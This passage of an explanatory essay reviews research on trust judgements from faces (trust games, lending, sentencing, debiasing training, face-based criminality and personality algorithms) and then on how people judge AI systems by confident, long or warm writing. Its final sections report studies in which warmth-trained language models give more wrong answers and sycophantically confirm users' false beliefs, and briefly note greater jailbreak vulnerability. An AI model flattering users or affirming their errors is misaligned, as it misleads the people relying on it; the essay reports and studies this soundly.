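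Looks also affect how much money people entrust to real partners. In *Revisiting the effect of trustworthy face and attractive appearance on trust* (Suo, Guo and Shen, 2022), 60 students in Shanghai played a trust game with 60 students from another faculty, whose photographs they saw on a screen. Eight students at a different university had rated the photographs. Trustors sent more money to people with trustworthy faces and to people with attractive ones. The attractive trustees were more likely to betray that trust, so sending them extra money was a mistake.

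A stranger's face can matter more than other facts about them. In Qi, Li and Du (2018), *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?*, 33 students split 10 yuan with each of a series of imaginary partners after seeing the partner's face and monthly income. On average, they gave 5.65 yuan to partners with trustworthy faces and 4.43 to the others. High earners received 5.19 yuan and low earners 4.89, so income made about a quarter as much difference as the face. In a similar experiment, the partner's nationality made no significant difference.

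### When the partner has a record

In another of their experiments, Rezlescu and colleagues showed 52 people a summary of how often each partner had returned money in earlier games. Participants invested an average of 67.39 virtual pounds in partners with a good record and 20.65 in those with a bad one. Partners with trustworthy-looking faces received 45.2 and those with untrustworthy-looking faces 42.4, a difference of 6 percent. The record made about 17 times as much difference as the face, but the effect of the face was still statistically significant.

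Participants invested 1.57 pounds more when a trustworthy-looking face accompanied a partner's record than when they saw the record alone, and 1.83 pounds less when the face looked untrustworthy. The effect was similar for good and bad records.

The researchers designed the records to be almost impossible to misread. A reference from a babysitter's previous employer is vaguer, so a parent may rely more on the photograph.

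People can also learn about a partner by playing repeatedly. In a 2010 experiment by Luke Chang and colleagues, participants played 15 rounds with each partner and learned to favor those who returned money. Looks had no significant overall effect on how much people invested, but among partners who did return money, those who looked trustworthy still received more than those who didn't. Yu and colleagues (2014) found that looks influenced investments in the early rounds, but that by the later rounds the partners' behavior influenced them instead.

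*Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior* (Schotz, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with imaginary money. Students played 15 rounds with each of four partners. Two partners returned half of the money in 12 rounds, and the other two did so in only 3. Students who believed the partners were human invested more at first in those with trustworthy-looking faces. Over the whole game, looks made no difference to the average investment.

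Their memory of the game was less accurate. Afterwards, students estimated that trustworthy-looking partners had returned money 51.1 percent of the time and untrustworthy-looking ones 46.6 percent, although both had done so equally often. These averages include a second group of students, who had played against computers pictured on a green or red background. A student who then advised a friend about these partners would pass on a slightly false record, much as participants did in the chain experiment described earlier.

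### Loans and rentals

An experimenter can change a face and keep everything else the same, so a difference in investment must come from the face. Records of real loans can't isolate the effect of the face, because borrowers who look trustworthy may differ from other borrowers in many other ways.

Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) studied a peer-to-peer lending website, where private individuals lend money to strangers, and had people rate how trustworthy would-be borrowers looked in their photographs. Those rated more trustworthy were more likely to get their loans, even though lenders could also see financial and demographic information. They also had better credit scores and defaulted less often, so the impressions were somewhat accurate in this market.

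Rezlescu and colleagues point out, however, that the pictures often showed more than a face, so it is unclear what the lenders were responding to. A picture of someone in a well-kept house may win trust and also reveal something about the person's finances. Borrowers also choose their own photographs, and a careful choice may be a sign of a careful borrower.

Ert, Fleischer and Magen (2016) found that Airbnb hosts in Stockholm whose photographs looked more trustworthy charged higher prices for comparable listings. Hosts set their own prices, so this doesn't prove that guests pay extra for a trustworthy face. The team also ran an experiment in which people chose between listings, and they were more likely to choose one with a trustworthy-looking host. Jaeger and others repeated the price analysis with about a thousand listings in New York. They found that attractive hosts charged more, but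 found no such link for trustworthy-looking hosts. The evidence that a trustworthy face affects choices is therefore better than the evidence that it affects prices.

### Sentences

Wilson and Rule (2015) compared photographs of men in Florida convicted of first-degree murder, some sentenced to death and others to life in prison. The photographs included 226 white men on death row and 226 serving life, according to Hong, Chua and Freeman's *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments* (2023). People who knew nothing about the cases rated the faces, and the men who looked less trustworthy were more likely to be on death row. Wilson and Rule found the same pattern in a small group of people who had been convicted and later exonerated, so guilt showing in the face can't explain the link in that group.

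Hong and colleagues used 400 of the photographs of white men in their own research and found that the link was small. If one of their untrained raters judged a face one standard deviation less trustworthy than average, the odds that it belonged to a man on death row were about 6 percent higher. With equal numbers of both sentences, this raises the chance from 50 to about 51.5 percent. An average of many raters would show a stronger link.

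The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The photographs came from the Florida prison service's website, and the researchers converted them to grayscale partly because the color of an inmate's uniform reveals his sentence. The men were therefore photographed after sentencing. A man on death row may look grimmer than one serving life, and people read a grim expression as untrustworthy. The courts may also have responded to differences between the crimes that happened to correlate with differences in appearance.

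Kramer and Gardner (2020) failed to replicate the link. Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of fewer faces, which also varied less in how trustworthy they looked. They found the link repeatedly among their own untrained participants, but they used photographs from the original study. Their result therefore shows that new raters form similar impressions of the same men, but not that the link would appear among prisoners in another state.

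Mock trials avoid these problems because the experimenter decides which face goes with which case. For *Can we reduce facial biases?* (2020), Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues wrote ten cases modeled on real small-claims cases, in which private citizens sue each other for modest sums. Each file had a summary of about 130 words, limited evidence on both sides, and photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant, one of whom looked trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. The team chose photographs of white men with extreme ratings and exaggerated their features with morphing software.

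The three groups that received no special treatment had 967 participants in total, who gave almost 10,000 verdicts. They ruled against untrustworthy-looking defendants 54.5 percent of the time and against trustworthy-looking ones 47.7 percent of the time, a gap of about 7 percentage points.

The true effect of looks may be smaller. In one experiment, 648 people gave a first verdict before seeing any photographs, and they too ruled more often against the defendants whose photographs looked untrustworthy (an odds ratio of 1.19, or about 4 points when verdicts are evenly split). The researchers had matched faces to cases at random, but in only four fixed arrangements, so the untrustworthy faces were probably paired with defendants who had slightly weaker cases. If the same imbalance affected all the groups, looks would account for about 3 of the 7 points.

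In a 1991 study of real small-claims courts, Zebrowitz and McDonald reported that baby-faced defendants, who tend to look honest, lost less often when the plaintiff accused them of doing something on purpose, but not when the accusation was negligence. The pattern is consistent with judges seeing baby-faced people as honest but careless, although the study was correlational.

### Why looks keep their pull

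People often know that other information is more useful than a face. In one experiment in Jaeger (2020), *Facial discrimination*, trust-game players could see either a photograph of their partner or how much the partner would gain by betraying them. Most (78.6 percent) chose to see the gain, which predicts betrayal better. But when players see a face alongside better evidence, they tend to use both.

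One explanation is that the impression comes first. People form an impression of a face within a tenth of a second, while reading a reference or a case file takes minutes, and they tend to adjust a first judgment too little when they learn more. Using the impression also takes almost no effort. Jaeger and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on faces just as much when they had to do a second task at the same time.

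Seeing a face first can't fully explain its influence, because it has at least as much influence when people see it last. Suo and colleagues describe a 2017 Chinese experiment in which participants saw a partner's face and a report of the partner's behavior, one after the other. In either order, the face affected how trustworthy participants found the partner, but the report did so only when it came before the face.

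In the mock trials, people who believed more strongly that faces reveal personality also relied more on looks, but the correlation was only .20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in that reliance. Many people who don't much believe in face reading must therefore rely on faces anyway. Stronger believers also tended to be more confident in their verdicts, in line with the misplaced confidence described earlier.

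Experience rarely corrects the habit, because people seldom learn what would have happened if they had ignored the face. Suppose a parent meets 100 babysitters over the years, half of whom look trustworthy, and 80 percent of each half are reliable. If the parent hires only the trustworthy-looking ones, 40 of the 50 prove reliable, so the rule seems to work. The parent never finds out that 40 of the 50 rejected babysitters would have been reliable too. Likewise, a trust game player who sends nothing to an untrustworthy-looking partner never learns what the partner would have returned.

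### Attempts to weaken the effect

The obvious remedy is to tell people that their impressions are unreliable. Before judging the ten cases, one group in a study by Jaeger and colleagues read a text of about 300 words explaining that impressions of trustworthiness are fast and widely shared, are often inaccurate, and lead to unfair treatment. A second group read the same text after trying to pick the convicted felon from each of ten pairs of faces. The experimenters told everyone in this group that they had got only four right. A third group read about the geography of Scotland.

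Both lessons slightly weakened the belief that faces reveal personality, from 3.80 on a seven-point scale to 3.59 and 3.50. Neither significantly changed the gap in verdicts between untrustworthy-looking and trustworthy-looking defendants, which was 7.8 points in the group that read about Scotland, 11.3 in the group that read the text and 6.7 in the group that also took the test. Bayes factors of 6.5 and 10.7 favored no effect of either lesson.

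The team then had participants give a verdict after reading the case without photographs, and let them revise it after seeing the faces. As the researchers had hoped, about 90 percent of first verdicts stayed the same. But when participants did change their verdict, the new one favored the more trustworthy-looking party 84 percent of the time. The gap between the two kinds of defendant was 18.4 points, compared with 5.4 among people who saw everything at once. Making participants think for at least 30 seconds before the first verdict only reduced the gap to 16.8 points.

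The researchers suggest that participants treated the photographs as important because nothing else in the file was new. A juror who is given one more item after reaching a decision may reasonably assume that somebody thought it was relevant. If so, the result is as much about how people interpret instructions as about faces.

Chua and Freeman, in *Facial Stereotype Bias Is Mitigated by Training*, tried to change the association between facial appearance and trustworthiness instead of arguing against it. Participants memorized 20 faces, each with a sentence about something the person had done, such as volunteering at a homeless shelter or taking a bribe. The behavior was bad for eight of the ten trustworthy-looking faces and good for eight of the ten untrustworthy-looking faces. A control group learned the same faces with names. The training took 60 short trials, and participants thought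 it was a memory test.

They then played a trust game with new faces, in which they could give each partner up to a dollar. With photographs of real people, the control group gave trustworthy-looking partners about 14 cents more than untrustworthy-looking ones, while the trained group gave them only about 1 cent more. With computer-generated faces, the gap was about 10 cents in the control group and nearly zero in the trained group. In a mock hiring exercise, participants rated how suitable each candidate was and how likely they would be to offer an interview. Training eliminated the advantage of trustworthy-looking candidates when the faces were real and halved it when they were computer-generated.

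Hong and colleagues gave participants the same training before they judged the Florida prisoners. Trained participants' ratings of trustworthiness no longer predicted who had received a death sentence. When participants instead recommended how severe each man's punishment should be, training weakened the link between their recommendations and the real sentences but didn't remove it. These recommendations were also ratings and didn't affect anyone's sentence.

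In their last experiment, 395 people judged the ten small-claims cases. Looks strongly affected the verdicts of untrained participants but had no significant effect on those of trained ones. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = .03), and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, so they could have chosen the analysis after seeing the data. A gap of about 3 points remained in the trained group. If the files paired faces and cases in the same way as before, the imbalance in the cases alone would produce a gap at least that large.

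| Attempt | Effect on beliefs or ratings | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the unreliability of impressions (Jaeger and colleagues) | Slightly weaker belief in face reading | No change in mock verdicts |
| Text plus a low score on a face-reading test (Jaeger and colleagues) | Slightly weaker belief in face reading | No change in mock verdicts |
| First verdict before seeing the faces (Jaeger and colleagues) | More confidence in verdicts | Mock verdicts followed looks more closely |
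| Training with reversed examples (Chua and Freeman) | Smaller or no advantage in job ratings | No advantage in trust-game payments |
| Training with reversed examples (Hong and colleagues) | Trustworthiness ratings no longer predicted real sentences | No significant effect of looks on mock verdicts |

Training might have worked by teaching people to stop looking at the faces. To check this, Hong and colleagues asked another group to rate how attractive the prisoners were. Training did not change how well these ratings predicted the sentences, so participants were still paying attention to the faces.

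But the lesson replaces one false pattern with another, since people with untrustworthy-looking faces are not mostly kind. It seems to work by canceling the old association, and neither team tested whether trained people judged strangers more accurately. Both teams used only white men's faces and measured the effect immediately after the lesson. Chua and Freeman note that similar exercises against racial bias tend to wear off within three or four days.

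A simpler measure is to leave the photograph out, which removes the effect of the face. Jaeger and colleagues caution that this is often impossible, because a defendant has to appear in court and a job candidate has to come to an interview. Where it is possible, their experiment suggests that the decision should be final before anyone sees the face. Participants gave their first verdicts without seeing the face, and the bias appeared when they could revise those verdicts after seeing it.

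## Whether machines find in faces what people miss

People may judge character poorly from faces because faces carry almost no information about it, or because people misread the information that is there. Learning algorithms can help separate these explanations. People's impressions correlate with behavior at about .14. If an algorithm predicted behavior much better than that, the photographs would have to contain something that people miss. If it failed, the photographs might contain little information, or the algorithm might have had too few photographs to learn from.

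### How a system learns from photographs

Researchers usually use a method called supervised learning. They collect photographs and give each a label, such as "convicted" or "not convicted". A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, turns the pixels of a photograph into a guess at the label. The training program compares the guess with the label and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the researchers test the network on photographs that were not used in training.

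For *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a system on 22,696 arrests and tested it on another 9,604. They left 19,009 more untouched until a journal had accepted the paper. Each arrested person appeared in only one group, so the system couldn't do well just by recognizing someone it had seen in training.

Testing a network on new photographs doesn't reveal a flaw shared by the whole collection they come from. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical collection where criminals all wear black hats and everyone else wears white ones. A network could sort every new photograph from that collection correctly by hat color and still be useless for detecting criminals.

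A system trained on people's ratings of trustworthiness learns to predict impressions, and it does this well. The network described earlier, trained on 65 physical features, predicted more than half of the variance in impressions of new photographs. But Keles, Lin and Adolphs warn in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* (2021) that such judgments are mostly either invalid or of unknown validity.

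A network that explains half of the variance in a panel's trustworthiness ratings correlates with those ratings at about .71. If the ratings correlate with behavior at .14, and the network's errors are unrelated to behavior, its predictions would correlate with behavior at .71 × .14, or about .10. To predict behavior better than the panel, a system has to learn from records of what people did.

### Identity photographs of criminals

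Wu and Zhang (2016) tested whether software could tell criminals from other men by their faces, using 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Police had published or supplied the pictures of 730 men labeled as criminals, and the researchers collected the other 1,126 from the internet. They cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, converted them to grayscale and evened out the lighting. Their best neural network classified 89.5 percent of the men correctly, compared with the 60.7 percent it would have gotten right by calling every man innocent.

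When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had not simply memorized the faces. Accuracy was still 77 percent after they added enough visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. But neither check would reveal a difference in how people had taken or chosen the two sets of pictures. The criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the noncriminals' came from the websites of organizations such as law firms and real estate companies. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any consistent difference between the sources would match the labels perfectly.

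Expression may be one such difference. The criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and eyes slightly closer together. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, notes that smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. That would explain the first two differences if the other men were smiling faintly, as the sample pictures suggest.

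Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov also published a rebuttal, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, in 2017. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. This is a weak defense, because a relaxed face is also a temporary expression. They admitted that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". They also had no information about the men's social status and expected accuracy to drop if they could control for it.

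Even if the 89.5 percent accuracy were genuine, the system would be little use in the general population. Wu and Zhang took 0.36 percent as China's crime rate and assumed that their network flagged 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of other men. Among 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 innocent men, so only 4.4 percent of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang say they strongly oppose any practical use of their method.

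A later study by Hashemi and Hall reported 97 percent accuracy with 10,000 pictures, but it had the same flaw. All the criminals' pictures were police mug shots from one collection, printed and then digitized with the same model of camera. The other pictures were photographs of live people from five different collections. The network could have learned to recognize digitized prints. Bowyer and colleagues report that the researchers agreed to retract the paper.

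Bowyer and colleagues also question whether the task makes sense. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. It is unclear which should be labeled "criminal", since none of these events changes his face in a distinctive way. This is a good argument against reading guilt from a face, but it doesn't rule out a statistical link between faces and crime. Men commit more crimes than women, for example, and a photograph usually shows a person's sex. Whether faces help predict crime beyond such obvious facts is a harder question.

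### Personality and careers

The largest tests have used personality questionnaires instead of criminal records. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) recruited 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers through social networks. The volunteers answered a questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. One neural network, trained on about two million faces from the internet, converted each photograph into 128 numbers that stay much the same across pictures of one person. A second network learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers.

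For 1,245 people whose data the researchers had held back, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at .14 to .36, depending on the trait and the person's sex. The average correlation was .24, enough to rank two random people correctly about 58 percent of the time. Correlations were highest for conscientiousness (.36 for men and .34 for women). In the earlier study of German students, the correlation for people's average ratings was .09 at most.

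The photographs may explain much of this difference. Kachur and colleagues asked for neutral expressions and no makeup, and removed unsuitable pictures, but the volunteers still chose which pictures to submit. The researchers accept that lighting, angle and slight expressions could carry information about personality, and that they cannot separate these from the shape of the face. In his Scientific American essay, Todorov describes how much picture choice can affect people's judgments. People guessed strangers' wealth correctly about 57 percent of the time from dating-site photographs, but only 51.5 percent from standardized ones.

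A 2017 study that Kachur and colleagues cite used three-dimensional scans taken under controlled conditions. Its predictions correlated with personality scores at .11 to .21 for men and −.06 to .11 for women. The sample included only 405 men and 429 women, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Some of the predictions also seem to reflect a general impression more than separate traits. Among women, conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) correlated at −.51 in the questionnaires but at −.77 in the predictions. Men who described themselves as open to new experience tended to describe themselves as agreeable too, but the networks predicted the opposite. Kachur and colleagues suggest that differences in picture quality could have strengthened the links between predicted traits. Age may also have helped the networks, because people tend to become more conscientious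 with age and the volunteers were between 18 and 60.

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) objects that Kachur and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as evidence that facial structure contains information about personality. The objection is sound, because a photograph can predict a questionnaire score through features other than the shape of the face.

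In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied an updated version of this algorithm, trained on 128,453 people, to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 graduates of American business schools. They combined the five predicted traits into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted pay in the first job after graduation. Men in the top fifth on this score earned 8.4 percent more than those in the bottom fifth, and women 11.8 percent more. Controlling for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as smiling reduced the gaps to 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women.

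A data company estimated the salaries from job title, employer, location and similar facts, so the result mainly concerns the kinds of jobs people got. Most of the variation in careers also remained unexplained. The traits predicted from LinkedIn photographs agreed closely with those predicted from business-school directory pictures taken eight years earlier on average, but stable scores can still be a poor measure of personality.

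Employers and admissions officers also see these people's faces. If they favor applicants who look dependable, an algorithm could predict careers without detecting any real difference in dependability. Guenzel and colleagues leave the mechanism to other researchers, but mention that the way others react to a person's face may also shape that person's personality. In the abstract of a 2026 version of the paper, they add that people tend to enter occupations that value their predicted traits, and earn more when they do. Both could happen if the algorithm detects personality, or if its predictions match employers' stereotypes.

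### Mug shots and judges

Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided some of this ambiguity by trying to predict judges' decisions. They trained their algorithm on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. The law requires judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The judges jailed about 23 percent of defendants.

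Given one jailed and one released defendant drawn at random, the algorithm that used only mug shots scored the jailed one higher 62.5 percent of the time. A version that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex did so 78 percent of the time. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest mug-shot scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The jailing rates for defendants arrested for violent and nonviolent offenses differed by only 4.8 points.

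Trustworthiness impressions explained little of the algorithm's predictions. Defendants rated one point more trustworthy-looking on a nine-point scale had a predicted chance of jail only about half a percentage point lower. To find out what else the algorithm was using, the researchers generated pairs of artificial mug shots that differed in their predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the differences. People described differences in grooming and in how heavy the face was. Judges released well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced defendants more often. In a separate experiment, participants playing the judge did the same when the researchers varied these features at random.

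The judges might have been right to use the face if it indicated risk. They jailed defendants about 7 percentage points more often when their mug-shot scores were 10 points higher. Based on how judges responded to predicted risk in general, the higher-scoring defendants would need a rearrest rate about 11.4 points higher to justify that difference. Among released defendants, the rate was only about 6.1 points higher. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges were making errors.

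But 6.1 points is still a sizable difference, and it shrank only to 5.7 after the researchers controlled for other information, so mug shots do help predict rearrest. This doesn't show that a face reveals honesty, since the police may be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way, and a mug shot also records someone's circumstances on a bad day. The researchers had no rearrest data for people who stayed in jail. To justify the judges' decisions, the link between the face and rearrest would have to be almost five times as strong among those people as among the released, which the researchers consider implausible.

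### Chatbots as perceivers

Vision-language models, the chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, can now rate a face's trustworthiness without special training. They learn largely from text and images that people have made, so their ratings are likely to reflect people's beliefs about faces.

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes 13 experiments with several models, mainly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o made more than 4,500 choices between pairs of faces that differed in features known to affect human judgments of competence and trustworthiness. The models showed biases similar to people's. Some experiments covered hiring, startup investment and serious crimes such as serial murder. Another used the faces of rhesus macaques. The models' training data contained no character judgments of these monkeys, so the models could not have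 been repeating published ratings.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five models for group bias by comparing how readily they linked personality traits to different people in pictures. The models tended to give negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. They also linked men with negative traits more readily than average, but hardly ever did so with women.

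Models' impressions don't exactly match people's. *VIGNETTE* (2025) reports that models associate glasses with competence, much as people associate them with intelligence. But the models rated attractive people low on morality, whereas people usually find attractive faces more trustworthy. The pictures showed more than faces, which may explain some of the difference.

None of these studies compared the models' ratings with how the people in the pictures behaved, so they measure agreement with human stereotypes, not accuracy. *FairLens* (2026) tests whether models decline to judge when a picture gives too little evidence for a judgment with serious consequences. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), two models often altered photographs of faces when asked to make the person look gay or straight, or of another race. Their refusals were inconsistent, and the altered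 faces often exaggerated stereotypes.

### Faces that belong to nobody

Nightingale and Farid reported in 2022 that people rated faces made by image generators as more trustworthy than real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites research with this result and several studies in which people judged synthetic faces to be more realistic than real ones. The synthetic faces came from a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, which pushes the first to improve.

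One proposed reason synthetic faces look more real than real ones is that they seem more average and more familiar. Their averageness could also explain why people trust them more, because people tend to trust faces close to the average. Newer generators can also imitate particular people. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that people can't reliably spot a fake even when they know what the person looks like.

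A synthetic face has no owner whose honesty it could reflect. Someone running a fake account can generate a hundred faces and use the most trustworthy-looking one, and some people have already used synthetic faces to make fake accounts more convincing and to harass others. Dishonest people in the earlier cleft chin example needed generations to acquire a trusted feature, but online they can do it in seconds.

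### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. The Act prohibits inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

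The Act does not specifically ban rating a job applicant's honesty from a photograph. It classes AI used to select applicants as high-risk, a category it allows under certain conditions. Guenzel and colleagues describe a patchwork of state privacy laws in the United States, where a proposed federal law failed to pass.

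## Polished self-presentation by AI systems

People who deal with an AI system usually have no face to judge, so they judge how it writes. Most such systems run on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. Its answers can be fluent, confident, warm, long or neatly laid out whether or not they are correct. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a system can convey confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it has demonstrated competence.

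A software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, may also describe itself. It may have an "agent card" that advertises its skills to other agents, or write a report on its work. Both contain claims that can be true or false, so they are more like a babysitter's application letter than a babysitter's photograph.

The questions about faces apply here too: whether judges agree, whether they are right and whether they act on the impression.

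### Confident and long answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Some participants judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions, up to professional level. Others judged answers by a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Each person judged 40 answers based on the accompanying explanations.

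The researchers compared these estimates with what they call the model's confidence, a number that chatbot users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so the researchers could measure how probable the chosen answer was compared with the alternatives. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

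They scored both kinds of confidence by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, while the participants' confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time.

This is still better than people do with faces, where using a panel's average rating to choose the more trustworthy of two people would be right about 54.5 times in 100. But the participants could also read the question and an argument for the answer, and they sometimes knew enough to spot a mistake.

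Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The researchers had chosen many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. People used to chatbots being right more often would naturally expect too much of them on these questions.

A second experiment varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each one expressed low ("I am not sure"), medium ("I am somewhat sure") or high confidence ("I am sure"). For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. The shortest version, about 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

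Confident wording raised participants' confidence for every model and both types of question, and so did length. The evidence for length was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations versus short ones and more than 100 for short explanations versus the bare statement. But people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for the bare statement, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by about 4 to 1.

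Three separate groups, who read answers from three models, interpreted "I am sure" and "I am not sure" in the same way. This shows consensus about what the phrases mean, but not how much two readers would agree about a particular answer. The experiment did not vary layout, so it can't show whether headings and bullet points have the same effect as extra length.

After giving their estimates, participants with multiple-choice questions chose an answer, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's. They were right 51 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45 percent with PaLM 2, almost the same as the models' accuracy of 52 and 47 percent.

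They had some idea of when to disagree. The model was right on only 39 percent of the questions where they overruled it, which implies that it was right on about 52 percent of those where they followed it. But their own answers to the questions they overruled were right only 33 percent of the time, so they would have done better by keeping the model's answers.

Wording that matches a model's confidence helps people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the judgments where the wording happened to match, cautious when the model's confidence was low and confident when it was high. Compared with people who had read the models' ordinary explanations, these participants more accurately estimated how often the model was right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because recognizing a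 doubtful answer doesn't supply a better one, though outside the experiment they could have looked up the answer.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones get far more of these questions right. Trusting a newer model by default leads to fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and a reader has time to check ten answers. If ratings follow bell curves and the reader judges as well as these participants did, checking the ten least convincing answers would catch about 0.9 of the five mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 for ten answers chosen at random. Choosing the ten answers by the model's own probabilities would catch about 1.7, if those probabilities were as informative as GPT-3.5's.

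### Training models to sound warm

Most studies of faces could not test how looking more trustworthy would affect people's honesty, but researchers can run almost the same experiment on language models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and tested whether they became less accurate. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, which is close to the first dimension of impressions from faces.

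Researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style, with more expressions of empathy, informal language and words like "we", while aiming to keep the content the same. They then briefly trained each model further, a process called fine-tuning, on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a good home computer to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned versions sounded warmer.

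The researchers put the original and warm versions through four tests with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The warm versions made more errors on every test:

| Test | Extra errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
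| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated that warmth training added 7.43 errors per 100 answers. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are well above this average and must describe the worst cases. Still, 7.43 more errors per 100 answers is a large increase when the original error rate is low. Averaged over the four tests, errors rose by 60 percent.

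In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's short research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models correctly reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The gap was larger when the user added something personal to the question. When the user mentioned feeling sad, warm models made 11.9 more errors per 100 answers than the originals. The gap shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model, and was 11 when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. A warm model is therefore more likely than the original to confirm a worried user's wrong guess. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views sycophancy.

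Ibrahim and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations. Fine-tuning of any kind might damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But after the researchers controlled for length, warmth still added 6.99 errors per 100 answers. They acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

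Warm and original models scored about the same on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest warm model scored 8.6 points lower than its original on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that four of the five models had changed only in tone.

Developers can also make a model warmer without training it, by putting standing instructions in a system prompt. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), reports that warm instructions also raised errors, though less consistently than training did. On questions that included a false belief, errors rose by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

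These experiments compare a model with a warmer version of itself. They don't show that the warmest chatbots on the market are the least accurate, because a company that is careful about tone may also be careful about accuracy. The human raters judged only warmth, so the results don't show how many users would have believed the wrong answers.

It is also unclear whether making a model warmer has to make it less accurate. On a related problem, Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, had found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

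Cheung and Yang asked whether the weakness comes from empathy itself or from the way researchers build the training data. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the conversation. Their reasoning is presumably that a model trained only on pleasant users has no examples of warmth and firmness together. Good nurses manage both, and some of their conversations are written down, so there is no obvious reason a model could not learn to do the same.

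### Reports that leave out obstacles

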